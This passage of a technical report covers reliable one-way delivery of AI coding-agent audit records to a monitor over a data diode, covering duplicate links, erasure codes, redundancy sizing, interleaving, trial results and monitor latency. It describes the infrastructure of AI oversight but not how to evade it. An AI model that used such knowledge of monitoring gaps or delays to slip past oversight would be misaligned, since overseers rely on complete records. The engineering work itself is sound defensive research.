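A site can also send the two copies over separate links. Stock exchanges commonly publish prices in two identical feeds, and trading firms use whichever copy of each message arrives first. Under the Parallel Redundancy Protocol, an industrial standard used in factories and electrical substations, each device sends every message over two separate networks, and the receiver keeps the first copy. *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* (2025) notes that a record then arrives as soon as its fastest copy does, with no wait for a repair. Over Wi-Fi, though, two copies use twice as much of a crowded radio band. Two diodes don't have this problem, and a second one can cost as little as $70.

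According to Begen and Perkins, sending copies at different times protects against a short interruption, while sending them over two links protects against a long one that affects only one link. A site can get both benefits with only two copies by sending the first over link A immediately and the second over link B ten minutes later. If link A is down for a day, the monitor still gets the records, but ten minutes late.

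Multiplying the loss rates of two links gives their combined loss rate only if the losses are independent. *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) concluded that even two Wi-Fi channels were probably not truly independent, but were close enough for duplication to work. *The Case for Redundant Arrays of Internet Links (RAIL)* considers two paths that share a segment. If each path loses a share p of packets on its own part and the shared segment loses a share s, the combined link loses 1 − (1 − p²)(1 − s), or roughly p² + s. With p at one in 1,000 and s at one in 10,000, the example site would lose about 2,000 records a day, compared with 20 if the paths shared no segment.

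On a diode, the shared segment is likely to be a computer. Almost all the loss that Story and den Besten measured occurred in the receiving computer, so a second fibre into the same receiving program would prevent little loss. The site needs two receivers with separate power supplies, and even then it would lose any record that the sending proxy dropped before copying it.

Separate machines can fail for the same reason. Story and den Besten had operating-system crashes on three different Mac minis, so a pair of them would share the fault. Andersen and colleagues describe two larger cases from 2001. A train derailment in a Baltimore tunnel disrupted at least four major US internet carriers, all of which had fibre running through the tunnel. The Code Red worm could crash certain Cisco routers as it scanned for new targets, whichever provider they were connected to. In Andersen and colleagues'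 own measurements, when the direct route lost a packet, a copy sent through another host was also lost 62 per cent of the time. Using different operating systems and receiving programs reduces the risk of a shared software fault, but the site then has two systems to maintain.

### Removing duplicates

Most records will arrive at least twice, and a monitor that counts both copies would report twice as many tool calls as the agents made. To prevent this, the sender usually puts the same sequence number on every copy of a record, and the receiver stores the first copy and discards the rest.

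The source should assign each record's number before anything copies the record. If a proxy numbers records as it sends them, back-dated repeats will get new numbers and look like new events. Comparing contents to find repeats is riskier, because an agent can make the same tool call twice. If the two records are identical, the receiver would delete a real one.

The receiver has to remember each number for at least as long as the longest delay between copies, and the sender must not reuse a number within that time. pydiode's numbers run only from 0 to 99, so a receiver could not use them to identify a copy that arrives ten minutes late. At one bit per record, remembering ten minutes of the site's numbers takes only 17 kB of memory, and remembering a full day's takes 2.5 MB.

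The receiver should verify a record's checksum or authentication code before marking its number as seen. Otherwise it could discard a good second copy because a damaged one arrived first. Before it discards any copies, it should also log which ones arrived. Begen and Perkins suggest using the losses common to both copies to adjust the delay between them. On a one-way link, an operator has to read the log and change the delay by hand.

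## How erasure codes rebuild missing packets

With an erasure code, the sender computes each repair packet from a whole block of packets, so the receiver can use it to rebuild whichever one is missing, while a second copy can replace only the record it duplicates.

### One parity packet

The simplest repair packet is a parity packet. The sender computes it with exclusive or (XOR), an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For example, a block might contain three four-bit packets: 1011, 0110 and 1100. XORing the first two bit by bit gives 1101, and XORing that with the third gives the parity packet, 0001.

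If the link loses the second packet, the receiver XORs the three packets it has. 1011 XOR 1100 gives 0111, and 0111 XOR 0001 gives 0110, which is the missing packet. This works because anything XORed with itself gives zero. Each surviving data packet appears twice in the receiver's sum, once on its own and once inside the parity packet, so it cancels out, leaving only the missing packet. *A Gentle Introduction to Erasure Codes* also starts with this method.

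Packets of 1,200 bytes work the same way. If records vary in length, the sender pads the short ones with zeros. It also includes each record's true length in the protected data so the receiver can tell where a rebuilt record ends.

One parity packet for every ten records adds 10 per cent to the traffic. If the link loses one packet in 1,000 independently, the example site would still miss about 200 records a day, compared with 20 if it sent everything twice. These records are in blocks that lost two or more packets, where the receiver can work out only the XOR of the missing packets. A second parity packet helps only if it weights the data differently, because one computed in the same way would be identical to the first.

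### Reed–Solomon codes

Reed–Solomon codes, which date from 1960, provide many such packets. The idea is easiest to see with a block of two data values, where it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. The example below uses arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so every result is from 0 to 6.

1. The data values are 3 and 5. The sender treats them as the heights of a line at x = 0 and x = 1, which gives f(x) = 3 + 2x.
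2. It extends the line to get two repair values. f(2) is 7, which becomes 0, and f(3) is 9, which becomes 2. It sends 3, 5, 0 and 2.
3. The link loses both data values. The receiver has f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 2, so it knows that the line rises by 2 at each step.
4. It follows the line back. f(1) is 0 − 2 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7, and f(0) is 5 − 2 = 3.

Any two of the four values are enough to recover the line. If only f(0) = 3 and f(3) = 2 arrive, the receiver can see that the line changes by −1 over three steps. Modulo 7, −1 is the same as 6, and dividing 6 by 3 again gives a slope of 2. Division always works here because 7 is prime. It can fail modulo 6, where if twice the slope is 4, the slope could be 2 or 5.

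For a block of k values, the sender uses a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 instead of a line. Exactly one such polynomial passes through k given points, so the receiver can rebuild the block from any k of the n packets sent. No code can do better, because fewer than k packets can't hold k packets' worth of data.

Computers store data in bytes, which have 256 possible values, and 256 is not prime. Practical codes therefore use a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own rules for arithmetic, in which division by anything except zero works. In the usual field of 256 values, addition is XOR and multiplication uses lookup tables. *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery* (Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues, 2011) gives tables in which 2 × 128 is 29, so the answer still fits in a byte. The sender applies the code to the first byte of every packet in the block, then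 to the second byte, and so on. A block of the site's records needs 1,200 of these calculations, all with the same weights.

Each packet needs its own value of x, so a block can have at most 256 packets, including repair packets, or about 1.1 seconds of the site's traffic. The IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, has specified Reed–Solomon codes for packet loss with units of up to 16 bits. These larger units allow far longer blocks but take more computing time.

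### Rizzo's matrices and the cost of decoding

The sender can compute each repair value from the data values using fixed multipliers, without working out a polynomial for every block. In the example, the first repair value is always 6 times the first data value plus 2 times the second, modulo 7. The second repair value is always 5 times the first data value plus 3 times the second, also modulo 7. With data of 3 and 5, the sums are 28 and 30, which leave remainders of 0 and 2, as before.

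*Effective erasure codes for reliable computer communication protocols* (Rizzo, 1997) describes a widely used implementation that gets these weights from a Vandermonde matrix. Each row of the matrix lists the powers 1, x, x² and so on for one value of x. If every row has a different x, any k rows give k equations that the receiver can solve for the k data values.

*An erasure code based on Vandermonde matrices* shows mathematically that Rizzo's code is a Reed–Solomon code used only to repair erasures, although Rizzo does not mention Reed–Solomon codes. The same code is in the zfec software library and in UDPcast, one of the programs that Story and den Besten tested on their diode. UDPcast's guide to satellite links gives an example setting with 6 repair packets for every 64 data packets, which lets the receiver rebuild any 6 that go missing.

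Decoding takes two steps. The receiver first inverts a matrix to solve the equations for the missing packets, then uses the resulting weights to rebuild each one. According to *Erasure codes based on Vandermonde matrices* (Rizzo, 1998), the first step takes time proportional to k × l², where k is the number of data packets in the block and l is the number missing. The second takes time proportional to k for each missing packet. If the site loses 10 packets from a block of 100, the first step takes on the order of 10,000 operations on single bytes. The second takes about 1.2 million, because it processes 100 packets of 1,200 bytes for each missing packet, so the matrix inversion adds little to the total.

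On a 266 MHz Pentium II, Rizzo measured a decoding speed of 62 MB a second divided by the number of missing packets being rebuilt. Encoding speed is about 62 MB a second divided by the number of repair packets. With ten repair packets per block, that 1998 computer could encode about 6.2 MB a second, roughly 22 times the site's average traffic. Using 16-bit units instead of bytes made the code three to four times slower.

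Longer blocks take more computation. At the same overhead, doubling the block length doubles both the number of repair packets and the number of data packets each one combines, so the work per record doubles.

### Random combinations

Fountain codes can protect much longer blocks, and the sender can make a practically unlimited number of different packets from each block. MacKay's *Fountain codes* compares these packets to drops of water collected in a bucket. The receiver needs slightly more than k packets, and it doesn't matter which ones.

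In the simplest version, the sender makes each coded packet by selecting each original packet in the block with probability one half and XORing the selected packets together. A pseudorandom number generator makes the selections, and the coded packet's header carries the generator's starting value so the receiver can reproduce them. Each coded packet that arrives gives the receiver one equation relating the original packets.

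With exactly k packets, the receiver can solve the equations only 28.9 per cent of the time, because some packets usually repeat information already in the others. With E extra packets, the chance of failure is at most 2⁻ᴱ. Twenty extra packets bring it below one in a million, whether the block has 100 packets or 10,000.

The problem is the amount of computation. For a block of 10,000 data packets, each encoded packet combines 5,000 of them on average, and solving the equations takes about a trillion binary operations. MacKay considers the method practical for blocks of up to about 1,000 packets.

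### LT codes and peeling

Luby, in *LT Codes*, reduced the work by combining far fewer packets at a time. The receiver can then use a quick method called peeling. In MacKay's example, a block has three packets, A, B and C, each a single bit. The receiver gets four combinations:

- A = 1
- A ⊕ B ⊕ C = 0
- B ⊕ C = 1
- A ⊕ B = 1

The symbol ⊕ means XOR. Decoding goes as follows:

1. The receiver looks for a combination that contains only one packet, and finds A = 1.
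2. It XORs A into the other combinations that contain it. The second becomes B ⊕ C = 1 and the fourth becomes B = 0.
3. B is now on its own, so the receiver XORs it into the two remaining combinations. Both give C = 1.

Peeling can get stuck even when the equations have a solution. Suppose the receiver has A ⊕ B, B ⊕ C and A ⊕ B ⊕ C. XORing the first and third gives C, but peeling can't start because every combination contains at least two packets.

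The sender has to choose how many data packets to combine in each packet it sends. For a block of k data packets, the best mix in theory is 1/k uncombined packets and 1/(d(d − 1)) combinations of d packets, for every d from 2 to k. Half the packets sent are then pairs and a sixth are triples. In practice, this mix works badly because random variation often leaves the receiver with no uncombined packet at some step. Luby's working version adds more uncombined packets, and some combinations of many packets so that every data packet is likely to be included at least once. MacKay reports that a well-tuned LT code can recover a block of 10,000 packets with about 5 per cent extra.

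Every data packet must appear in at least one combination that arrives, which sets a minimum amount of work. For the chance of missing any packet to be at most δ, the combinations must include about k × ln(k/δ) packets in total, counting repeats, where k is the number of data packets. For 10,000 packets and a 1 per cent chance of failure, each combination includes about 14 packets on average, compared with 5,000 if a coin flip decides whether to include each packet.

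### Raptor codes and RaptorQ

That average still grows with the length of the block. *Raptor Codes* (Shokrollahi, 2006) keeps it constant by adding a precode, a second erasure code that the sender applies first. MacKay explains the idea with combinations of three packets on average. These miss about 5 per cent of the packets in a block, because the chance that a packet appears in none of them is about e⁻³. The sender therefore uses the precode to enlarge the block by about 5 per cent before making the combinations. In MacKay's illustration, the precode turns 16 packets into 20. The receiver recovers 17 of the 20 from 18 combinations, then uses the precode to recover the original 16.

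RaptorQ is the latest code in this family, and lidi, ANSSI's diode program, uses it. A RaptorQ block can hold up to 56,403 packets, about four minutes of the site's traffic. Luby and colleagues require decoders to fail at most once in 100 attempts with exactly k packets, once in 10,000 with one extra, and once in a million with two extra. The count k includes any padding packets that the encoder adds to reach a standard block size; the sender doesn't transmit these, and the receiver fills them in itself. Guaranteeing the same rates with coin-flip combinations would take 7, 14 and 20 extra packets.

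Part of the improvement comes from using byte arithmetic for some of the precode. When the receiver is one equation short, a random equation has a one-in-two chance of adding nothing new if its coefficients are bits, but a one-in-256 chance if they are bytes.

The required failure rates are averages for packets picked at random from all those the encoder can produce. A telemetry receiver gets mostly original packets, so its failure rate could differ somewhat.

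Being able to make unlimited repair packets is less useful on a diode than on an ordinary network, because the sender never finds out that a block needs more. It still helps when the sender transmits repairs after a delay. Suppose the site sends each record immediately and again ten minutes later, and the link loses 40 per cent of the packets each time. Two copies would leave 16 per cent of the records missing. If the second transmission carried new RaptorQ repair packets instead, the receiver would get about 1.2 packets per record in total, which is enough to rebuild every record.

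Repair packets add no less overhead than a second copy if the receiver is down for the whole first transmission, because it then needs at least as many repair packets as there were records. Delayed repairs also need a longer block-number field than RaptorQ's standard header provides. That field allows only 256 values, so with blocks of 1,000 records the site would start reusing them after 18 minutes.

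### Sending the original packets unchanged

With an LT code, every packet is a combination, and the receiver can decode very little until slightly more than k have arrived. Then it recovers nearly everything at once. This is a poor fit for audit records because the site would take 43 seconds to fill a block of 10,000, and the monitor would have almost no records from that block during that time. If too few packets arrived, the monitor could lose most of the 10,000 records.

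A systematic code avoids this by sending the original packets unchanged and adding repair packets. The monitor can read each record as soon as it arrives and waits only for the missing ones. If the receiver can't rebuild those, it still has all the others.

Parity is systematic, and so is the Reed–Solomon example, because the sender transmits the 3 and the 5 unchanged. In *Dummynet and Forward Error Correction*, Rizzo begins with a non-systematic version, which uses the data as the polynomial's coefficients and sends only values of the polynomial. Rizzo then rearranges the matrix so that its first k rows reproduce the data.

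Fountain codes are harder to convert to a systematic form, in which the original packets are sent unchanged. Shokrollahi points out that sending the originals before the usual combinations doesn't work well. Suppose 10 packets are missing from a block of 1,000 and each repair packet combines three originals. Only about 3 per cent of the repair packets would include a missing packet, and the rest would give the receiver no new information.

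RaptorQ avoids the problem with an extra layer of packets that the sender never transmits:

1. The sender solves a set of equations to find intermediate packets from which the fountain code would produce the k originals as its first k outputs.
2. It sends the originals, numbered from 0 to k − 1, and then further outputs as repair packets, numbered from k upwards.
3. The receiver uses each packet's number to work out which intermediate packets it combines. Once it has enough packets of either kind, it solves for the intermediate packets.
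4. It uses them to regenerate the missing originals.

The receiver starts without any of the intermediate packets, so almost every repair packet tells it something new.

With a systematic code, the receiving program can deliver part of a block if it is written to do so. CrabeDeFrance advises lidi's users to configure at least a couple of repair packets, because otherwise they can lose a whole session to one damaged packet. A designer should check what a program does with an incomplete block before using it for audit records.

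### Sliding windows

Even with a systematic block code, the receiver can't rebuild a missing record until the sender has finished the block and sent repair packets. In the version of lidi that Story and den Besten tested, the default block holds 734,928 bytes. Filling it would take 2.6 seconds at the site's average rate, and longer during quiet periods unless the sender closed the block early.

Sliding-window codes reduce this delay for continuous streams. The sender computes each repair packet from the most recent data packets instead of dividing the stream into blocks. In RFC 8681, a 2020 IETF specification, the sender combines these packets using pseudorandom weights. Each repair packet's header identifies the range of packets it covers and the seed used to generate the weights.

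Suppose the site sends a repair packet after every 10 records, and each repair packet covers the latest 100 records. If record 57 goes missing, the repair packet after record 60 covers records 1 to 60, so the receiver can rebuild the missing record as soon as that packet arrives. The receiver waits at most about 10 records, or 43 milliseconds, to repair a single loss. A block code that sends 10 repair packets after every 100 records has the same overhead, but a record lost at the start of the block takes more than 400 milliseconds to rebuild.

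Bursts reduce the advantage. If the link loses records 51 to 60, the receiver has ten unknowns and needs ten repair packets, the last of which comes after record 150, so recovery takes about as long as with the block code. If the link also loses any of those repair packets, record 51 falls outside the window before the receiver has enough equations to solve for all ten records.

### Software, patents and a comparison

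The table assumes that LT codes send only combinations and that the other families are systematic. The software column covers the diode programs in Story and den Besten's survey, plus zfec.

| Family | Repair packets needed | Delay | Computation | Software | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR parity | One per block, for a single loss | Missing records wait for the end of the block | Very low | Easy to write | Public domain |
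| Reed–Solomon | One per loss | Missing records wait for the end of the block | Per record, rises with block length | UDPcast, zfec | Public domain |
| LT | About 5% of a 10,000-packet block, plus one per loss | Nearly all records wait for the end of the block | Per packet, rises slowly with block length | None in the survey | Probably expired |
| RaptorQ | One per loss, plus one or two to make failure rare | Missing records wait for the end of the block | Per packet, roughly constant | lidi | Qualcomm owns many |
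| Sliding window | One per loss, occasionally one more | Missing records wait for the next few repair packets | Rises with window length and losses | None in the survey | Not established |

Patents generally last 20 years from filing. Shokrollahi's 2006 paper dates the patent on Raptor codes to late 2001 and cites Luby's patents on LT codes, so these patents have probably expired. RaptorQ is newer. Story and den Besten warn that lidi may infringe Qualcomm's RaptorQ patents, and a patent filed in 2011, when RaptorQ was standardized, could last until 2031. A site that wants to use lidi should get legal advice for the countries where it operates.

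The programs also differ in how much code an auditor has to read, which matters because the receiver processes data from an untrusted system. UDPcast has 7,709 lines of C and needs no other libraries. lidi has 3,592 lines of Rust, but its dependencies add another 887,355.

Speed is unlikely to affect the choice between Reed–Solomon and RaptorQ at the site's 2.2 Mbit/s. CrabeDeFrance reports that a single lidi thread can encode and send up to 3 Gbit/s on a modern processor. Reed–Solomon is the better starting point for this site because it wastes no repair packets and has no patent problem. RaptorQ is more attractive if the site needs blocks lasting many seconds or minutes.

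### Damaged and forged packets

An erasure decoder treats every packet that arrives as correct. In the Reed–Solomon example, suppose the receiver has only the two repair values and the second arrives as 3 instead of 2. The line now seems to rise by 3 at each step, so the receiver calculates data values of 1 and 4 instead of 3 and 5, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

A spare packet can reveal the problem. If the original 5 had also arrived, it would not fit the line, though the receiver still couldn't tell which of the three values was wrong. With enough spare packets, the receiver could identify the damaged one. CrabeDeFrance notes that RaptorQ can in theory repair damaged data this way, which would allow operators to turn off UDP checksums. The manual advises against turning them off, because with too much damage or too few repair packets, lidi would decode corrupted blocks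 and pass them on.

Luby and colleagues warn that a single corrupted packet can ruin everything the receiver decodes from it. They recommend checking packets as they arrive, and checking the decoded data against a SHA-256 hash before passing it on. The hash catches any corruption the packet checks miss, but because it covers the whole block, it can't show which records are wrong. If the sender adds an authentication code to each record before encoding, the receiver can check each rebuilt record separately and keep the good ones.

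An erasure code also can't show who sent a packet. The methods are public, so anyone who can put packets on the link can produce valid-looking data and repair packets. Luby and colleagues recommend digital signatures to prove the source. *Transferring data into a partially isolated system* (Pukšta, 2025), a master's thesis from Vilnius, describes a one-way protocol that uses RaptorQ to make up for lost packets and cryptography to prove the sender's identity and protect against altered or replayed packets. Pukšta's sender was about as fast as HTTP/3, a modern web protocol, but the receiver couldn't keep up.

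## Choosing how much redundancy to send

A receiver can rebuild a block with five repair packets after losing any five of its packets, but not after losing six. To choose the number of repair packets, a designer has to estimate how often a block will lose more packets than the code can replace. The steps are:

1. Set a target for residual loss, the share of records still missing after repair. A count is easiest to work with, such as one record a month.
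2. Take two figures from the link's test log: the rate of scattered losses and the length of the longest burst.
3. Choose a block length. Longer blocks make better use of the same overhead, but a missing record may wait until its block ends.
4. Add enough repair packets to meet the target against scattered losses.
5. Divide the longest burst by the number of repair packets and round up. Interleave that many blocks, which means sending packets from each of them in turn.
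6. Work out the delay and the traffic. If the delay is too long, add repair packets and repeat step 5.
7. Run the loss test again with the code switched on, because coding gives both computers more work.

The target for the example site is one missing record a month, or one in 600 million. The calculation below starts with blocks of 100 records and the pessimistic assumption that scattered losses affect one packet in 1,000.

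### Scattered losses

If the link loses each packet independently with probability p, a block of n packets that includes r repair packets fails with probability:

P(fail) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = r + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i packets from n. With 100 data packets and 5 repair packets, an overhead of 5 per cent, the first term makes up almost all of the sum. It covers the case where exactly six packets go missing. There are about 1.6 billion ways to choose six packets from 105. Any particular six go missing with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and the other 99 all arrive with probability 0.91. The full sum is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The site sends 200,000 blocks a day, so one would fail about every nine years.

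| Repair packets per 100 records | Failed blocks | Missing records, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 a day | 1,900 a day |
| 2 | 32 a day | 95 a day |
| 3 | 0.8 a day | 3 a day |
| 4 | 1 every 59 days | 1 every 12 days |
| 5 | 1 every 9 years | 1 every 590 days |
| 6 | 1 every 610 years | 1 every 93 years |

The last column assumes that the receiver keeps the records that arrived from a failed block. Five repair packets easily meet the target, but four are too few. By comparison, sending every record twice would leave 20 records missing a day and require 20 times the overhead.

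Block length matters as much as overhead. Sending one repair packet for every 20 records also adds 5 per cent overhead, but the site would lose about 400 records a day, because a block that loses two packets can't use a spare repair packet from another block. Ubuntu's manual page for *udp-sender*, UDPcast's sending program, recommends 8 repair packets per 128 over 4 per 64 for the same reason.

### Bursts and interleaving

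The nine-year figure holds only if packet losses are independent. If six adjacent packets are lost, the block fails at 100 of the 105 possible starting points. At the other five, the burst spans two blocks and neither loses more than five packets.

The link described earlier loses one packet in a million, in bursts that average 20. Its loss rate is a thousandth of the one in the table, yet a block with five repair packets would fail about every 30 hours. In *Forward Error Correction for Low-Delay Interactive Applications*, Badr, Khisti and colleagues show the same effect with two sequences that lose equal numbers of packets. When the losses are spread out, a block of two data packets and one repair packet is enough. When five packets in a row are lost, the block needs ten data packets and five repair packets, which keeps the overhead the same but makes the delay much longer.

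Interleaving spreads a burst of lost packets over several blocks. In an example from Udpcast, the sender keeps eight blocks open, each with 6 repair packets for 64 data packets, and sends a packet from each in turn. The receiver can then rebuild a run of 48 missing packets, compared with 6 without interleaving.

The longest cluster of lost packets that Story and den Besten saw on their diode was 109 packets. With five repair packets per block, the site needs 22 blocks to survive a cluster that long, since 109 ÷ 5 is 21.8. Record 1 goes into block 1, record 2 into block 2, and so on through block 22, then record 23 goes into block 1 again. The repair packets follow in the same rotation. Any 110 consecutive packets then include exactly five from each block.

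Grouping the blocks delays repair. The sender has to collect 2,200 records before all 22 blocks are full, which takes 9.5 seconds at the site's average rate. A record lost near the start of the group waits that long for repair.

A sender that fills each block with consecutive records and then shuffles them for transmission delays every record, not just the lost ones. Weng, Shih and Chou (2017), in *Interleaved coding and sequential transmission scheme for packet-level forward error correction*, analyse the reverse arrangement, in which the sender spreads records over the blocks but transmits each one as soon as it appears. The rotation above works this way, so it adds no delay to records that arrive safely.

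A different code would not shorten the 9.5 seconds by much. To rebuild 109 missing records, the receiver needs at least 109 repair packets sent after the burst began. At 5 per cent overhead, the sender takes 2,180 records, or 9.4 seconds, to produce that many. Sliding-window codes repair single losses much sooner, but the same limit applies to them. Roca and Teibi's *RFC 8681* derives the window size from the maximum delay. For a maximum of two seconds, its formulas give the site a window of 347 records. At 5 per cent overhead, only about 17 repair packets cover any one record before it leaves the window, so the code could not repair a burst much longer than 17 records.

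A designer who wants a shorter delay therefore has to send more repair packets. The table gives the settings that survive a burst of 109, with blocks of 100 records.

| Repair packets per block | Blocks to interleave | Longest wait for a repair | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 9.5 s | 2.3 Mbit/s |
| 10 | 11 | 4.8 s | 2.4 Mbit/s |
| 20 | 6 | 2.6 s | 2.7 Mbit/s |
| 40 | 3 | 1.3 s | 3.1 Mbit/s |

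All four use less than 0.4 per cent of a gigabit link, so this site has no reason to send fewer repair packets. It also shouldn't treat 109 as a maximum, because Story and den Besten saw only eight incidents of that kind. With 40 repair packets and six interleaved blocks, the site could survive a burst of 240 lost packets and wait at most 2.6 seconds.

The delay grows as traffic slows. If the sending proxy releases a backlog at 10,000 packets a second, 22 blocks fill in 0.22 seconds. On a quiet night with a tenth of the usual traffic, they take a minute and a half. The sender therefore needs a timer to close unfinished blocks and send their repair packets.

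One long block is an alternative to interleaving. A RaptorQ block of 2,200 records with 110 repair packets has the same overhead and delay as the 22 short blocks, and it can recover almost any 110 missing packets. The short blocks fail if any one of them loses six packets. Interleaving is mainly useful with codes that can't handle long blocks, such as Reed–Solomon with byte arithmetic. According to Ubuntu, UDPcast interleaves at most 1,024 data packets, so 22 blocks could hold only 46 each. Eight blocks of 128 with 14 repair packets each would survive a burst of 112 lost packets with 11 per cent overhead.

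### What the delay means for a monitor

Only the missing records are late if the monitor reads the others as they arrive. If it reads records in strict order, one missing record can hold up more than 2,000 others for 9.5 seconds.

Even with the time the model needs between calls, an agent could take several more steps before the monitor saw the missing record. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 430,000 tool calls from roughly 4,300 sessions with coding agents, or about 100 calls a session. According to the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, 61.3 per cent of the calls with a measured duration took less than a second.

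An extra 9.5 seconds would make no difference to a monitor that reviews interactions after they end, such as OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which IT Brief UK reported reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. The delay would matter to a monitor meant to halt an agent partway through a task. That monitor needs a separate path for its stop command, since the diode can't carry one, and the site should give it the 1.3-second setting or better.

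Most of these codes were designed for live video, where a packet that arrives too late is useless to the viewer. Roca and Teibi nevertheless suggest that receivers keep decoding for about twice the permitted delay, because old packets can help rebuild newer ones. An audit receiver has a stronger reason to keep decoding, since a record that arrives too late for an alarm still belongs in the archive.

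### What happened in trials

Story and den Besten tested two programs that use erasure codes, again with 10,000 transfers for each setting. Both ran on Linux with the default 213 kB receive buffer. UDPcast interleaved eight blocks of 128 packets.

| UDPcast's repair packets per 128 | 500 Mbit/s | 750 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.62% | 76.99% | 77.97% | 78.79% |
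| 8 | 99.78% | 99.05% | 96.67% | 96.63% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 99.87% | 99.61% | 99.63% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 99.88% | 99.91% |

The only settings at which every transfer succeeded were 32 repair packets, a quarter as many as the data packets, combined with a rate limit of 750 Mbit/s or less.

lidi has no rate limit of its own, so they varied only its repair data. Its default block fills about 500 packets.

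| lidi's repair data | Repair packets per block | Transfers that succeeded | Transfers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (default) | 10 | 99.29% | 71 |
| 10% | 50 | 99.53% | 47 |
| 25% | 125 | 99.95% | 5 |
| 50% | 250 | 100% | 0 |
| 100% | 500 | 100% | 0 |

At lidi's default setting, 79 of the 10,000 transfers lost packets to a full receive buffer, and 71 of those failed. The failed transfers lost a median of 57 packets, and the other eight lost a median of 2.5. The formula for scattered losses would not have predicted these failures. The loss rate was very roughly five packets in a million, and if those losses had been independent, the chance of losing more than ten packets from one block would have been so small that no practical number of trials would show a failure.

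Most of the difference comes from the clustering of losses. Story and den Besten expect that many of lidi's losses came from the same block, and the failure counts fit that explanation. Fifty repair packets, slightly fewer than the median loss of 57, prevented only about a third of the failures. With 250 repair packets, 93 transfers lost a median of 52 packets, and all 93 succeeded.

UDPcast's results point to a second cause, the processing that coding requires. Without a code, a UDPcast transfer fails if it loses any data packet, and on average 21 per cent failed. With 8 repair packets per block, 49 per cent of transfers lost packets to a full buffer. The code added only 6 per cent to the traffic, but transfers took between 54 and 74 per cent longer. The most likely explanation is that coding kept the receiver from emptying its buffer in time, and so caused some of the losses it then repaired.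 The code still did more good than harm, because it repaired 96 per cent of the transfers that lost packets. lidi's results show no clear sign of this effect. The number of transfers with losses rose from 79 to 93, which could easily be chance.

Story and den Besten conclude that erasure codes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliable transfers. The claim that they are not sufficient is well supported. A receiver that falls far enough behind can lose more packets than any reasonable code can replace, and both programs failed at their default settings.

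The first half holds for what they tested. Their own programs, minimal and pydiode, use no erasure code, and at some settings all 10,000 transfers succeeded. But even a good receiver can't prevent rare losses, which would average 0.4 records a day at the example site, so the site needs some redundancy, whether codes or copies. The trials also put the codes at a disadvantage, because UDPcast and lidi send packets of under 1,500 bytes, which are harder for a Linux receiver to handle than the 65,507-byte packets that minimal and pydiode used. Even so, lidi with 50 per cent repair data was the fastest reliable program, at 1.61 seconds a transfer, compared with 2.35 for pydiode and 3.98 for UDPcast.

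Both sets of results support their advice to reduce packet loss first and add a code afterwards.

### How failure looks from the receiving side

The receiver's software determines how many records the site loses when a block fails. If six data packets are missing from a block of 100 records, the site loses six records when the receiver releases the rest, and all 100 when it discards the block.

Some programs discard far more than that. One is a fork of lidi, documented by CrabeDeFrance, that aims to recover better from packet loss, according to Lidi's introduction. In the fork, a session is one TCP connection from the source program. Lidi's *Session* explains that if the receiver can't decode a block, it abandons the session, discards every later block and waits for a new session to begin. If the site opened a new session every hour, it would lose an average of half an hour of records, or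 about 417,000, to one failed block. With a new session every minute, it would lose about 7,000 on average. The manual therefore tells users to close and reopen their connections often.

CrabeDeFrance gives the fork's default block as 60,000 bytes with 6,000 bytes of repair data. That is about 41 data packets and 4 repair packets, so losing five adjacent packets can end a session.

The receiver also has to decide when to stop waiting. Lidi's *Timers* describes two limits. If packets are missing from a block and no more arrive for one second, the receiver tries to decode with what it has. If no blocks arrive for five seconds, it closes the session. A sender that pauses longer between bursts would need different settings.

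Other failures produce no message. When a transfer failed in Story and den Besten's tests of ANSSI's version of lidi, the receiving program kept running until they stopped it after 60 seconds. ANSSI's *Oneshot Lidi* lists an option to abort when no data has arrived for a chosen time, but the test commands did not include it, so the trials don't show whether it would have helped.

UDPcast's receiver once ran for hours without finishing. Story and den Besten infer that it had missed the opening "hello" packet, which tells it how to read the transfer. When they reran the sender by hand, the receiver finished and reported success, so a supervising script that checked only the exit code would have recorded a normal transfer. They tried sending an extra hello packet, but the problem came back.

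An operator of any of these programs should therefore watch the records coming out, since a running process may be waiting for data that will never arrive. When UDPcast gives up on a block, it prints a list of the missing packets. Ubuntu suggests using this list to adjust the error-correcting code, with more interleaving if there are long runs of missing packets, and larger blocks with proportionally more repair packets if the loss rate varies a lot.

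### Stronger protection for the most important records

A site may care more about some records than others. For example, an agent's request for new permissions may matter more than its hundredth file read. *Priority Encoding Transmission*, by Albanese, Blömer and colleagues, describes a scheme that lets the user choose what share of the packets the receiver needs to recover each part of a message. Every packet carries a piece of every part. In one example, the receiver can recover the most important 15 per cent of the message from any 60 per cent of the packets, the middle part from any 75 per cent, and the rest from any 95 per cent.

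The cost is simple to calculate. Data that must survive on a share s of the packets takes up 1/s times its own length, and Albanese and colleagues proved that no scheme can do it in less. The example's 800 words become:

120/0.6 + 300/0.75 + 380/0.95 = 200 + 400 + 400 = 1,000 words

The overhead is 25 per cent. Protecting the whole message at the highest level would take 1,333 words, an overhead of 67 per cent.

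Woo and Cheng's *Prioritized LT Codes* takes a different approach, designed for space missions. Peeling starts with uncombined packets and uses them to decode pairs, so the encoder makes all the uncombined packets and a set number of the pairs from high-priority data. In simulations, the decoder recovered that data first and was more likely to have it when decoding stopped early. It recovered low-priority data about as well as it did without prioritization.

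Neither scheme suits live audit records particularly well, because both send packets that the monitor can't read on their own. Sending the important records as usual and then repeating them is simpler. If they make up 1 per cent of the site's traffic, three extra copies of each add 3 per cent to it. Repeating the last 24 hours of important records every hour adds 24 per cent, whereas doing the same for all records would add 2,400 per cent.

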